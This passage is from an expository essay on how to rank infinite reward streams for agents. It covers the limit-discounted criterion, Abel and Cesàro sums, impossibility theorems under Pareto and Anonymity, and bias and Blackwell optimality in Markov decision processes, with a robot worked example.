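| 0.999 | 0.50025 | 0.49975 |

A discounter pays slightly more to avoid delaying the stream that starts with a reward, but both prices tend to ½ as δ approaches 1. More generally, Nakamura shows that if a bounded stream has a long-run average, (1 − δ)V tends to that average as δ rises to 1, a result Georg Frobenius proved in 1880. The average is therefore the price that discounters approach as they become more patient.

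Jonsson and Voorneveld turn this idea into a way of ranking streams, the limit-discounted criterion. Under this criterion, u ≽ v if

lim inf (as δ → 1) of (u₁ − v₁) + δ(u₂ − v₂) + δ²(u₃ − v₃) + … ≥ 0.

Subtracting the streams before taking the limit matters because separate limits can again give two infinities. For example, the discounted sums of (2, 2, 2, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, …) both grow without bound as δ approaches 1. The discounted sum of the differences often converges to a finite number even when the separate sums do not.

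For u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (c, u), the differences are 1 − c, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Their discounted sum is

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … − c = 1/(1 + δ) − c,

which tends to ½ − c. The criterion ranks u higher if c is below ½ and (c, u) higher if c is above ½, and at c = ½ the streams are equally good. It thus ranks the pair for every c, including all the values between 0 and 1 for which overtaking and catching-up do not.

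### Abel and Cesàro sums

The calculation assigns the value ½ to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no ordinary sum because its running total alternates between 1 and 0. Mathematicians have two standard methods for assigning values to such series.

- The Abel sum multiplies the terms by 1, δ, δ², …, adds them up, and takes the limit as δ rises to 1. For this series it is the limit of 1/(1 + δ), which is ½.
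- The Cesàro sum, which has its name from the Italian mathematician Ernesto Cesàro (1859–1906), averages the running totals. Here the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and their averages are 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, which also tend to ½.

Neither method changes the value of a series that already has an ordinary sum, as *The Cesaro operator* (2022) notes for Cesàro's method and *Sums and averages* (2010) for Abel's. Frobenius's theorem also implies that any series with a Cesàro sum has the same Abel sum. The converse is false, and 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is a counterexample. Its running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, …, and their averages keep moving between 0 and values near ½, so it has no Cesàro sum. Its Abel sum is ¼, by a formula in *Sums and averages*.

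For two reward streams u and v, the cumulative difference s_T is the running total of u − v through time T. The Cesàro sum of u − v is the long-run average of s_T, written s̄. When this average exists, the limit-discounted criterion ranks u at least as high as v exactly when s̄ ≥ 0. A designer can then rank the streams by averaging s_T, without computing any discounted sums.

### Three axioms that fix the ranking

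The limit-discounted criterion satisfies Strong Pareto, Additivity and the compensation principle. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove in their Theorem 1 that if u − v eventually repeats or has a finite sum, every ranking that satisfies these three axioms agrees with the limit-discounted criterion on u and v.

The two machines from the previous section illustrate the proof. The batch machine earns u = (3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, …) and the steady machine earns v = (1, 1, 1, …), so the cumulative difference is the stream s = (2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, …).

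1. Each term of u − v is the change in the cumulative difference from one step to the next. This means that u − v = s − (0, s). In the example, (2, 1, 0, 2, …) − (0, 2, 1, 0, …) = (2, −1, −1, 2, …), which is u − v.
2. By Additivity, only differences matter, so u ≽ v exactly when s ≽ (0, s). Choosing between the two machines has become a question about delay, namely whether s loses anything from a delay without payment.
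3. The average of s is 1, so s ∼ (1, s) by the compensation principle.
4. By Strong Pareto, (1, s) ≻ (0, s). So s ≻ (0, s), and the batch machine is better.

The same argument works whenever s is bounded and has an average, and it settles the case that overtaking left open. The last comparison is then between (s̄, s) and (0, s), which differ only at the first step, so u ≽ v exactly when s̄ ≥ 0.

| Batch machine's rewards | Batch total minus steady total, repeating | Average of the difference | Result |
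|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, … | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | batch machine is better |
| 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, … | −1, 1, 0 | 0 | equally good |
| 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, … | −1, −2, 0 | −1 | steady machine is better |

The average also measures the size of the advantage. In the top row, the batch machine's advantage equals a single extra reward of 1. Averaging solves the truncation problem from the previous section because it gives every point in the cycle equal weight, so the ranking doesn't depend on any single cutoff.

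If u − v has a finite sum, s tends to that sum, and so does the average of s. Strong Pareto, Additivity and the compensation principle therefore imply Total Utility. They also imply Anonymity, the equal treatment of dates that the first section introduced as a separate axiom, because swapping two rewards produces differences that sum to 0.

When the long-run averages of u and v differ, s grows without limit and the compensation principle does not apply to it directly. The proof therefore lowers some rewards in the better stream so that the averages match. Let u = (0, 3, 0, 3, …) and v = (1, 1, 1, …), which average 1.5 and 1. The cumulative difference is −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, … and keeps rising. Now lower u by 1 at every second step from step 5 on to get u′ = (0, 3, 0, 3, −1, 3, −1, 3, …). This stream averages 1, and its cumulative difference from v is 0, 2, 0, 2, … from step 5 on, which also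 averages 1. So u′ ≻ v by the steps above. Strong Pareto gives u ≻ u′, so u ≻ v by transitivity.

Jonsson extends the theorem to all streams that come from stationary policies in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Such a stream can combine a repeating pattern with a remainder that has a finite sum, so the difference between two of them may not fit either case in Theorem 1. The same three axioms still imply the same ranking as the limit-discounted criterion for every such pair.

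He also shows that none of the three axioms is redundant. Overtaking satisfies Strong Pareto and Additivity but not the compensation principle, and the average rule satisfies all but Strong Pareto. For Additivity, he constructs a ranking in which u ≽ v if, after inserting some number of average rewards into each stream and rearranging finitely many rewards, u is at least as large at every step. This ranking puts (3, 5, 1, 1, …) above (4, 2, 1, 1, …), because swapping the first two rewards of the first stream gives (5, 3, 1, 1, …), which is at least as large at every step. But adding (−1, 1, 0, 0, …) to both original streams gives (2, 6, 1, 1, …) and (3, 3, 1, 1, …), which the ranking can't compare. A designer who rejects Additivity, for example to protect the worst-off steps, can therefore accept the average as compensation for delay without accepting the rest of the limit-discounted ranking.

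### Where the criterion disagrees with catching-up

The limit-discounted criterion also satisfies Anonymity, Stationarity, Total Utility and Continuity (Theorem 2), so it has every property in the previous section's table. Stationarity holds because putting the same reward at the start of both streams adds 0 to the discounted sum and multiplies the rest by δ, which tends to 1. For Continuity, Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that the lower limit of the discounted sum is never below the lower limit of the average of s₁, …, s_T. If s_T is positive from some step on, both lower limits are at least 0.

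According to Theorem 3, if u ≽ v under the Basu–Mitra, overtaking or catching-up criterion, then u ≽ v under the new limit-discounted criterion. Strict preferences under Basu–Mitra remain strict, but some strict preferences under overtaking and catching-up become ties.

The clearest case is the stream u from the previous section, which has a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Catching-up ranks u strictly above its delayed version, (0, u). But u has only 19 rewards in the first million steps, and its long-run average is 0. By the compensation principle, the delay therefore needs no compensation, and (0, u) ∼ u.

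There are reasonable arguments for both answers. The case for a tie is that the delay cancels no reward and the two totals are equal except at a share of steps that tends to 0. The case against it is that u keeps regaining a lead of a full unit and never falls behind. Proposition 1 is consistent with both answers, because it rules out indifference at any price other than 0 but allows a strict preference at 0. Anyone who wants to keep catching-up's answer has to restrict the compensation principle.

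If the gap contains even a small reward, such as 0.001, the limit-discounted criterion ranks the delayed stream higher. Catching-up does not rank the pair, because u is 0.999 ahead at the increasingly rare reward steps and 0.001 behind at all others. For an agent that has to choose, ranking this pair is probably more useful than strictly preferring u when the gap reward is exactly 0, as catching-up does. This doesn't settle whether an agent should repeatedly accept small rewards for delay.

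### Streams with no price for delay

The limit-discounted criterion still leaves some pairs unranked. Jonsson and Voorneveld take their example from *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013). The stream a has rewards of 0 from step k! to step 2k! − 1 for every whole number k ≥ 1, where k! = 1 × 2 × … × k, and rewards of 1 at all other steps. The zeros occupy steps 1, 2–3, 6–11, 24–47, 120–239 and so on, with much longer stretches of ones between the later blocks.

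This stream has no long-run average. At the end of a late block of zeros, about half of all rewards so far are 0, so the running mean is near ½. The next block of ones is long enough to bring the mean back towards 1. The lower limit of the running mean is ½ and the upper limit is 1.

Discounting reduces these swings but does not remove them. For a discount factor δ, the price of delay is 1 minus the discounted weight of the zeros. The block that starts at step k! has a weight of approximately x − x², where x = δ^(k!). This weight peaks at ¼ when x = ½. The other blocks then have almost no weight, because the earlier ones are much shorter and the later ones are very far away. So as δ rises towards 1, the price of delay falls to about ¾ whenever a block reaches its greatest weight, and returns to nearly 1 in between.

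If the payment r lies strictly between ¾ and 1, the discounted sum of a − (r, a) keeps changing sign, and the criterion ranks neither stream above the other. For r ≤ ¾ the original stream is better, and for r ≥ 1 the delayed stream is better. In their version of the example, Jonsson and Voorneveld compare a − (0, a) with (r, 0, 0, …). The differences are the same, so by Additivity the outcome is the same.

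Every bounded stream without a long-run average has a similar gap. Bishop and colleagues cite a theorem by G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showing that, for a bounded stream, (1 − δ)V converges as δ approaches 1 only if the running mean also converges. The compensation principle therefore covers every bounded stream for which (1 − δ)V converges. Even a simple environment can produce streams outside this class. Bishop and colleagues describe a process with one state and two actions, one of which costs 1 and the other 0. A policy that chooses between them by the date can produce any sequence of zeros and ones, including a.

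### The effective-horizon objection

Another commenter on *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* objects that discounting makes the problem finite. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1. For any discount factor δ and any small number ε, the weight of a reward falls below ε by some step t₀, often called the effective horizon, and the rewards after t₀ add at most ε/(1 − δ) to the total. A stream could be far better at every step after t₀ and still rank lower because of a tiny disadvantage before it.

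The objection is correct for any fixed δ. Suppose u is 0.03 worse than v at the first step, equal to it until step 917, and better by 2 at every step after that. At δ = 0.99, this advantage has a discounted value of only about 0.02, so v ranks higher.

It does not apply to the limit-discounted criterion, as the post's author replied after a correction from Jonsson. At δ = 0.999, the discounted value of the same advantage is about 799, and it grows without bound as δ approaches 1, so the criterion ranks u higher. Moving the start of the advantage to step one million, or to any other finite step, does not change the ranking, because the weight of every fixed step tends to 1.

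A large discount factor cannot replace the limit. For every δ below 1, we can start the advantage late enough that the discounted sum ranks v higher. So no single discount factor reproduces the limit-discounted ranking on all pairs, and the objection applies again to a designer who uses δ = 0.9999 as an approximation.

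## Can any rule rank every pair of streams?

Even the limit-discounted criterion leaves some pairs unranked, such as a stream without a long-run average and its delayed version. Several theorems show that such gaps are hard to avoid under two axioms: Strong Pareto, by which raising any reward makes a stream better, and Anonymity, by which swapping two rewards leaves a stream equally good. The theorems differ in their other assumptions.

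### The impossibility results

In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that no complete ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, Anonymity and continuity. This continuity concerns small changes at every step, unlike the earlier Continuity axiom, which concerns truncations. Suppose a sequence of streams approaches u, so that their largest gap from u at any step shrinks to 0. If every stream in the sequence is at least as good as v, then u must be at least as good as v, and if v is at least as good as every stream in the sequence, then v must be at least as good as u.

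Strong Pareto, Anonymity and continuity conflict, as an example shows. Let s = (1/2, 1, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, …), which contains the run 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 for every n from 2 up. By Strong Pareto, (1, s) is better than (0, s). For any n, we can rearrange (0, s) by moving the 0 to where 1/n was, 1/n to where 2/n was, and so on through the run, with the 1 at the end moving to the first step. By Anonymity, the new stream is as good as (0, s), but it differs from (1, s) by at most 1/n at any step. As n grows, these rearranged streams approach (1, s), so by continuity (1, s) and (0, s) are equally good, which contradicts Strong Pareto. The argument does not use completeness, so overtaking, catching-up and the limit-discounted criterion all violate this kind of continuity.

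In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved without the continuity assumption that no score can represent a ranking that satisfies both Strong Pareto and Anonymity, as Jonsson and Voorneveld report. The result holds even if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. The proof assumes that such a score W exists and derives a contradiction.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as r₁, r₂, r₃, …. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream with a 1 at step n if rₙ < p, and a 0 otherwise.
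2. Let y(p) be x(p) with its first 0 changed to a 1. By Strong Pareto, y(p) has a higher score than x(p), so there is an interval between the two scores.
3. Take any q larger than p. Infinitely many fractions lie between p and q, so x(q) has all the 1s of x(p) and infinitely many more. By Anonymity, we can move the one extra 1 in y(p) to a step where x(q) also has a 1. By Strong Pareto, x(q) then has a higher score than y(p).
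4. The interval for q therefore lies entirely above the interval for p. As in the earlier argument about overtaking, this is impossible, because there are too many real numbers for each to have its own interval.

A ranking can be complete even if no numerical score represents it. For example, we can order all pairs of real numbers by their first entry and break ties by the second, but we cannot assign each pair a single real number that reproduces that order. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking of streams satisfying Strong Pareto and Anonymity exists. One way to obtain such a ranking is to extend overtaking by picking an unranked pair, deciding it either way, adding every comparison that transitivity then requires, and repeating until every pair is ranked. The Axiom of Choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary choices at once, guarantees that a finished ranking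 exists.

Completing the overtaking ranking can give arbitrary results. Let u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …), and let (c, u) be the stream that gives c in the first period and delays u by one period. Overtaking does not rank these two streams for any c between 0 and 1, so one completion ranks (0.01, u) above u, and another ranks u above (0.99, u). By Proposition 1 in the previous section, each of these completions violates Additivity or Stationarity.

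William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) showed that nobody can prove Svensson's theorem without the Axiom of Choice. According to Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Lauwers showed that any complete ranking with Strong Pareto and Anonymity yields a "non-Ramsey set". Such a set comes from coloring every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue so that each one has infinite subsets of both colors. No coloring rule that we can write down in the usual way does this. The name refers to Frank Ramsey, who also wrote the 1928 paper on saving.

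A complete ranking provides such a coloring. For an infinite set S with elements n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …, let a be the stream with 1s from n₁ up to just before n₂, from n₃ up to just before n₄, and so on. Let b be the stream with 1s from n₂ up to just before n₃, from n₄ up to just before n₅, and so on. Color S red if a ≻ b and blue otherwise. Suppose all infinite subsets of some infinite set H were blue, and let S be one of them. Then b ≽ a, because the ranking is complete. Deleting n₁ from S turns a into b, and turns b into a without its first block of 1s. The smaller set is also blue, so a without that block is at least as good as b. By Strong Pareto, a is strictly better than a without that block, so a ≻ b, which contradicts b ≽ a. A similar argument that deletes three elements shows that the subsets cannot all be red.

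The theorems therefore allow a complete ranking of all bounded streams to exist, but they rule out an explicit one that a designer could program. An explicit complete ranking may still exist on a smaller set of streams. For example, the limit-discounted criterion ranks every pair of streams from stationary policies in a finite Markov decision process.

### What a weaker Pareto axiom allows

Strong Pareto requires a strict preference for one stream over another if it is never worse and is better at even one step. Dubey and Laguzzi study a weaker condition, Almost Weak Pareto, which requires this preference only if the stream is never worse and is better at all but finitely many steps. They prove that a score satisfying this condition and Anonymity exists exactly when the set of possible one-period rewards has no subset ordered like the integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …).

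- A score exists for every finite set of rewards, for {1, 2, 3, …} and for {−1, −2, −3, …}. It also exists for the rewards 0, 1/6, 1/4, …, which rise towards ½, combined with 1, 5/6, 3/4, …, which fall towards ½.
- No score exists for the integers, for the interval from 0 to 1, or for the set {…, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …}.

The last set is bounded, so the order of the rewards matters, not their size. Dubey and Laguzzi also prove that when no score exists, every complete ranking satisfying the two axioms yields a non-Ramsey set. Any given set of rewards therefore has either an explicit score or no explicit complete ranking satisfying both axioms.

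Dubey and Laguzzi score streams whose rewards are drawn from 1, 2, 3, … by how often each reward occurs. The stream with fewer 1s is better. If the numbers of 1s are equal and finite, the stream with fewer 2s is better, and so on. If the comparison reaches a reward that both streams contain infinitely often, they tie. To turn these counts into a number, Dubey and Laguzzi fix a list of benchmark counts and add 1/2ˢ to a stream's score for each benchmark s that it matches or beats.

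This score would be a poor objective for an agent. It ranks (1, 2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 3, 3, 3, …) because the first stream contains one 1 and the second contains two, even though the second has the higher cumulative reward from step 4 on. It also ranks (2, 1, 2, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …) equally, since both contain infinitely many 1s. The theorem shows when a score exists, but further axioms would be needed to ensure that the score is acceptable.

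Dubey and Laguzzi compare their result with earlier ones for stronger conditions. In each row below, one stream is never worse than the other, and the condition sets how often it must be better before a rule must strictly prefer it.

| Pareto condition | Steps at which the stream must be better | Reward sets with an anonymous score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | at least one | none with two or more rewards |
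| Infinite Pareto | infinitely many | none with two or more rewards |
| Asymptotic density-one Pareto | a share that tends to 1 | finite sets only |
| Almost Weak Pareto | all but finitely many | sets with no subset ordered like the integers |
| Weak Pareto | every step | sets with no subset ordered like the integers |

Computers store rewards with finite precision, so an agent's rewards come from a finite set. This helps with the last three conditions but not with Strong Pareto, where the problem arises even with only two possible rewards.

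### The dispute over order

Anonymity covers only finitely many swaps. A stronger version, under which every rearrangement leaves a stream equally good, contradicts Strong Pareto. For example, (0, 1, 0, 1, …) can be rearranged into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) by moving the 1 at step 2 to step 1, each remaining 1 two steps earlier and each 0 two steps later. The new stream is better at the first step and the same at every other step, so Strong Pareto ranks it higher.

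Some economists make the more modest demand that w = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) tie, since swapping steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and so on turns one into the other. As the first section showed, any rule that ties them must violate either Strong Pareto or Stationarity. Fixed-step overtaking violates Stationarity, and the long-run average violates Strong Pareto.

*Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility* (Ng 1995) defends limiting neutrality between times to finitely many interchanges. After any finite number of the swaps above, the cumulative difference between w and the new stream returns to 0 and stays there. After infinitely many, w is ahead by 1 at every odd step, so the difference never settles. This is a good reason to treat the infinite case differently, so accepting neutrality about each swap doesn't commit anyone to neutrality about all of them together. People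 who take this view can keep Strong Pareto and Stationarity and use the compensation principle to put w ahead by ½, but their rankings depend on the order of the steps.

### Applying the same rearrangement to both streams

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, object to this dependence. Ramsey thought that a person's position in time should not matter. Also, if infinitely many people live in a single generation, there may be no natural order for adding up their welfare. Their axiom, Permutation Invariance, requires that for any rearrangement π applied to both streams, u ≽ v exactly when π(u) ≽ π(v). It does not require u and π(u) to be equally good, so it is compatible with Strong Pareto.

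But these two axioms rule out completeness, even with the Axiom of Choice. The philosopher Amanda Askell's argument uses only streams of 0s and 1s. Let w have its 1s at the odd steps and v at the even steps. One rearrangement exchanges w and v, so if either were strictly better, the other would be too. Now suppose they tie, and let w⁻ be w with its first 1 changed to 0. Then w ≻ w⁻ by Strong Pareto, and since v ∼ w, also v ≻ w⁻. But another rearrangement exchanges v and w⁻, which gives w⁻ ≻ v, a contradiction. So w and v must be unranked.

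Goodman and Lederman then add Quasi-Independence: if u ≽ v, then mixing both with the same third stream in the same proportions preserves the ranking. For streams that take only finitely many different values, they prove that one ranking includes every comparison made by any ranking that satisfies the three axioms. In this ranking, u ≽ v if the sum of the differences uₜ − vₜ is non-negative or diverges to plus infinity, regardless of the order in which we add them. On these streams, it coincides with both time-invariant overtaking and the Basu–Mitra criterion, so no ranking that satisfies the three axioms can compare a pair that those two criteria leave unranked.

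These gaps are large. For example, the streams (3, 0, 3, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) are unranked, although the first has a 50% higher average reward. Suppose the first were at least as good as the second. Rearranging the constant stream does not change it, so by Permutation Invariance every rearrangement of the first stream is also at least as good as (1, 1, 1, …). Take the four rearrangements with 3s at steps 1, 5, 9, …; 2, 6, 10, …; 3, 7, 11, …; and 4, 8, 12, …. By Quasi-Independence, their average, (¾, ¾, ¾, …), must be at least as good as (1, 1, 1, …), which contradicts Strong Pareto. A similar argument, with the 0s spread out instead of the 3s, rules out the opposite ranking.

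Anyone who wants more comparisons can question Quasi-Independence. Goodman and Lederman describe another ranking that satisfies, of the three axioms, only Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance. It puts (2, 0, 2, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) because every gain of 2 outweighs every loss of 1. The theorem also does not extend to streams with infinitely many different values. The order-free sum does not rank (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, ½, 0, ⅓, …), but a ranking that satisfies all three axioms can put the first above the second, since the gains stay at 1 while the losses shrink to 0.

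### Ranking by the long-run average

Another way to avoid the impossibility results is to rank streams by their long-run average. In 2026, Nakamura revised the paper on impartial utilitarianism and retitled it *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*. The new version derives this ranking from each of two sets of axioms. Both sets include continuity in Diamond's sense and uniform Pareto, the weakened form of Strong Pareto from the previous section.

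One set also contains Periodic Anonymity, under which a repeating stream stays equally good if we rearrange the rewards in the same way in every cycle, so (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are equally good. Two further axioms let us add the same repeating stream to both sides of a comparison between repeating streams, and judge other streams by repeating their first T rewards forever, for suitable T. The other set uses ordinary Anonymity instead, along with an axiom that lets us add the same amount to both streams at one step. Together, these two axioms let us move reward between any two steps without changing a stream's value, so we can replace each of the first T rewards with their mean. A consistency axiom then extends the resulting comparison to the full streams.

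Ranking by the average is complete and continuous on the bounded streams that have an average, but it ignores any change to finitely many rewards. Any continuous ranking that satisfies Anonymity has some of this insensitivity, because those two conditions alone force a tie between (0, s) and (1, s) in Diamond's problem.

Nakamura also shows how to extend the ranking to bounded streams without an average. One explicit way is to score a stream u by the lower limit of

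(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

as δ rises to 1. Every bounded stream has such a score, so an explicit rule can rank every pair if we accept uniform Pareto instead of Strong Pareto. But the upper limit satisfies Nakamura's axioms just as well, and the two can disagree. For the stream a from the previous section, with its growing blocks of zeros, the lower limit is ¾ and the upper limit is 1. A constant stream of 0.8 is therefore better than a under one rule and worse under the other.

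The lower-limit rule also violates Additivity. It treats a and the constant stream of ¾ as equally good, but subtracting a from both gives streams with scores of 0 and −¼. To keep Additivity for all bounded streams, Nakamura uses a theorem whose proof relies on the Axiom of Choice, and leaves open whether this can be done without the axiom.

### Do times or persons bear value?

What the entries in a stream represent determines whether a ranking may depend on their order. A machine produces its output in a definite order, and rearranging that output would describe a different process. Persons have no such order, even if they live at different times. Whether the entries represent times or persons also affects Strong Pareto, because being better at every time is not the same as being better for every person.

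Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, illustrates the conflict with a case he calls Ordeal, based on an example by James Cain. One person is born in each period and lives for two periods. The first has welfare −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64, and so on. Every life is good overall, with totals of 2, 8, 32, …. But the total in each period is negative, at −2, −4, −16, −64, …, because each person's gain coincides with the next person's larger loss. This world is worse than one in which everyone always has welfare 0 if times bear value, but better if persons do. The numbers here grow without bound, but a bounded version is possible in which the losses and gains rise towards 1.

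Many philosophers conclude that persons bear value, which creates difficulties when a choice affects who is born. Jonsson adapts Derek Parfit's example of a society that can conserve a resource, with welfare (2, 2, 2, 2, …), or deplete it, with welfare (3, 3, 1, 1, …). Total welfare under conservation is 2 lower after two periods, equal after four and higher from the fifth on, so conservation is better under overtaking. But if the two futures contain entirely different people, the person-centered principles in the literature cannot compare them, because no person exists in both.

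Jonsson proposes that value belongs to "people at times", such as the person born in period 5, whoever that turns out to be. He bases this on Parfit's No Difference View, which holds that it should not matter morally whether a choice also changes who will exist. Ordeal is then better than a world of zeros, since each such person has a good life, and conservation is better than depletion. People at times also have a natural order, because the person born in period 5 could not have been born in period 6, even though a particular person might have been born later. On this view, criteria that depend on order can rank (2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, …) above (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, …), a pair that Askell regards as incomparable.

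The proposal can conflict with the interests of particular people. In a case from Askell, a freezer holds infinitely many embryos, and an island has room for one person at a time. Suppose welfare on the island alternates between 1 and 2. By thawing the embryos in a different order, we can give the first person a good period instead of a bad one while everyone else does as well as before. The new order is better if the bearers of value are persons, but nothing has changed if they are people at particular times. Jonsson sees this as a problem for the person-centered view, because on that view people have no natural order, yet the order of thawing matters. Someone who cares about the first person could reply that the order matters here only because it changes how well that person lives.

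Jonsson assumes in his argument that there is one birth per period, at the same times in every future. He accepts that cases with different birth times need a more flexible notion of people at times. So if an agent's rewards stand for the welfare of people whose births it can delay or bring forward, anyone using overtaking or the compensation principle must also decide which people to compare.

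## Do these criteria always pick out a best policy?

A policy can produce a different reward stream from each starting state. Jonsson calls a policy optimal under a ranking if, from every starting state, its stream is at least as good as that of every other policy. Gaps in the ranking make this hard to satisfy, because a policy is not optimal if there is even one other policy that the ranking cannot compare it with.

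### Three states and one decision

Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller published an example in 1968 in which no policy passes this test, and Jonsson gives a variation with three states. We can describe it with the robot from the earlier sections.

- Start: the battery is full and an odd job is on offer. The robot can work, which earns 2 and leads to Empty, or take the job, which earns c and leads to Full.
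- Empty: the robot recharges, earns 0 and moves to Full.
- Full: the robot works, earns 2 and moves to Empty.

The robot makes only one decision, at Start. Working gives u = (2, 0, 2, 0, …), and the job gives (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), which is (c, u). If c is strictly between 0 and 2, neither overtaking nor catching-up ranks these streams, as we saw earlier, so neither criterion has an optimal policy.

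The long-run average has the opposite problem. Both streams average 1, so both policies are optimal for every c.

The gap under catching-up depends on the robot's perfectly regular cycle. If each recharge has a 1% chance of failing and leaving the robot in Empty for another step, the expected reward u_T still alternates at first but gradually settles at about 0.995. The cumulative difference, u_T − c, therefore settles at 0.995 − c, so under catching-up the robot should work if c is below 0.995 and take the job if c is above it. However, randomness does not always produce a best policy. Jonsson cites a 1999 paper by Andrzej Nowak and Oscar Vega-Amaya, who found an ergodic process (one where the starting state does not affect long-run averages) with no overtaking-optimal policy.

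### Gain and bias

The gain g(s) of a stationary policy is its long-run average expected reward from state s. To find its bias h(s), we subtract the gain from every expected reward and take the long-run average of the running totals

(u₁ − g) + (u₂ − g) + … + (u_T − g), for T = 1, 2, 3, ….

The robot's rewards from Full are 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and its gain is 1. The running totals of reward minus gain are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which average to a bias of +½. The totals from Empty are −1, 0, −1, 0, …, so the bias is −½. A full battery is therefore worth 1 more than an empty one.

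The bias at Start is the first reward minus the gain, plus the bias of the next state:

- Working: 2 − 1 − ½ = ½.
- Taking the job: c − 1 + ½ = c − ½.

A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest gain from every state and, among the policies that do, the highest bias from every state. Working is bias-optimal exactly when c ≤ 1, and taking the job exactly when c ≥ 1. The difference between the two biases, 1 − c, is also the Cesàro sum of u − (c, u), so the limit-discounted criterion gives the same answer.

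This agreement holds for every process with finitely many states and actions. Jonsson credits David Blackwell with introducing the limit-discounted criterion for decision processes in 1962, and Arthur Veinott with average overtaking in 1966. Average overtaking compares two streams by the lower limit of the average of s₁, …, s_T. In 1969 Steven Lippman showed that the two criteria have the same optimal policies in finite processes. Different authors call these policies 1-optimal, 0-discount optimal, nearly optimal or bias-optimal. In infinite processes, a policy that is optimal under average overtaking is always optimal under the limit-discounted criterion, but the reverse can fail.

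### Blackwell optimality

At c = 1, both policies are bias-optimal. A stricter standard separates them. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some δ₀ below 1 such that the policy maximizes the discounted sum for every δ between δ₀ and 1. In the robot example, the discounted advantage of working is

2/(1 + δ) − c.

At c = 1, the advantage of working equals (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is positive for every δ below 1, so working is the only Blackwell-optimal policy. The advantage tends to 0 as δ approaches 1, so the two policies are equally good under the limit-discounted criterion.

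| Criterion | c ≤ 0 | 0 < c < 1 | c = 1 | 1 < c < 2 | c ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | both | both | both | both | both |
| Overtaking or catching-up | work | neither | neither | neither | job |
| Bias, or limit-discounted | work | work | both | job | job |
| Blackwell | work | work | work | job | job |

Blackwell's tie-break still discounts later rewards slightly. If we ranked one stream above another whenever its discounted sum was larger for every δ close enough to 1, then (1, 0, 0, …) would be strictly better than (0, 1, 0, …), because 1 is larger than δ. This violates Anonymity, so someone who shares Ramsey's objection to discounting has no reason to accept the tie-break as a judgment of value. They can still use it to settle on one policy, because every Blackwell-optimal policy is also bias-optimal.

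A Blackwell-optimal stationary policy exists in every finite process. Pitera and Stettner (2026) outline the traditional proof in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*. For a fixed stationary policy, the discounted value from each state is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The difference between two such ratios is zero either everywhere or at only finitely many values of δ. There are finitely many stationary policies, so we can divide the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The policy for the interval ending at 1 is Blackwell-optimal.

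For the robot with c = 1.5, working is better when δ is below 1/3, and the job is better when δ is above it. In general, this threshold is 2/c − 1, which rises to 0.980 for c = 1.01 and 0.998 for c = 1.001. At c = 1 exactly, working is best at every δ. A tiny change in one reward can therefore move the threshold from near 1 to 0, so a designer who only has an estimate of c cannot know which δ is large enough. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe the same discontinuity as an obstacle to methods that rely on this threshold when the process is uncertain.

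### The optimality equations

If we know the process, we can find these policies by solving a nested set of equations, without comparing whole streams. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for action a in state s, and let E[·] be the average over possible next states s′.

- Gain equation: g(s) = max E[g(s′)], over all actions in s.
- Bias equation: g(s) + h(s) = max (r(s, a) + E[h(s′)]), over the actions that reach the maximum in the gain equation.
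- Correction equation: y(s) = max (−h(s) + E[y(s′)]), over the actions that reach the maximum in both the gain and bias equations.

The gain equation rules out any action that lowers the best average the agent can still achieve. A policy whose actions also reach the maximum in the bias equation is gain-optimal. The bias equation has infinitely many solutions for h, but the correction equation, which has an extra unknown y, leaves only one, the optimal bias. Any policy whose actions reach the maximum in all three equations is bias-optimal.

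In the robot example, the best gain is 1 from every state, so the gain equation does not rule out any actions. The bias equation requires h(Full) = h(Empty) + 1 but does not fix either value. In the correction equation, y(Empty) = −h(Empty) + y(Full) and y(Full) = −h(Full) + y(Empty). Adding these gives h(Empty) + h(Full) = 0, so h(Empty) = −½ and h(Full) = ½, as before. At c = 1, both actions reach the maximum in the bias equation. Since y(Empty) is ½ higher than y(Full), only working, which leads to Empty, reaches the maximum in the correction equation, and working is also the Blackwell-optimal choice. Further equations of the same form separate policies that are still tied, and the Blackwell-optimal policies are those that are best at every level.

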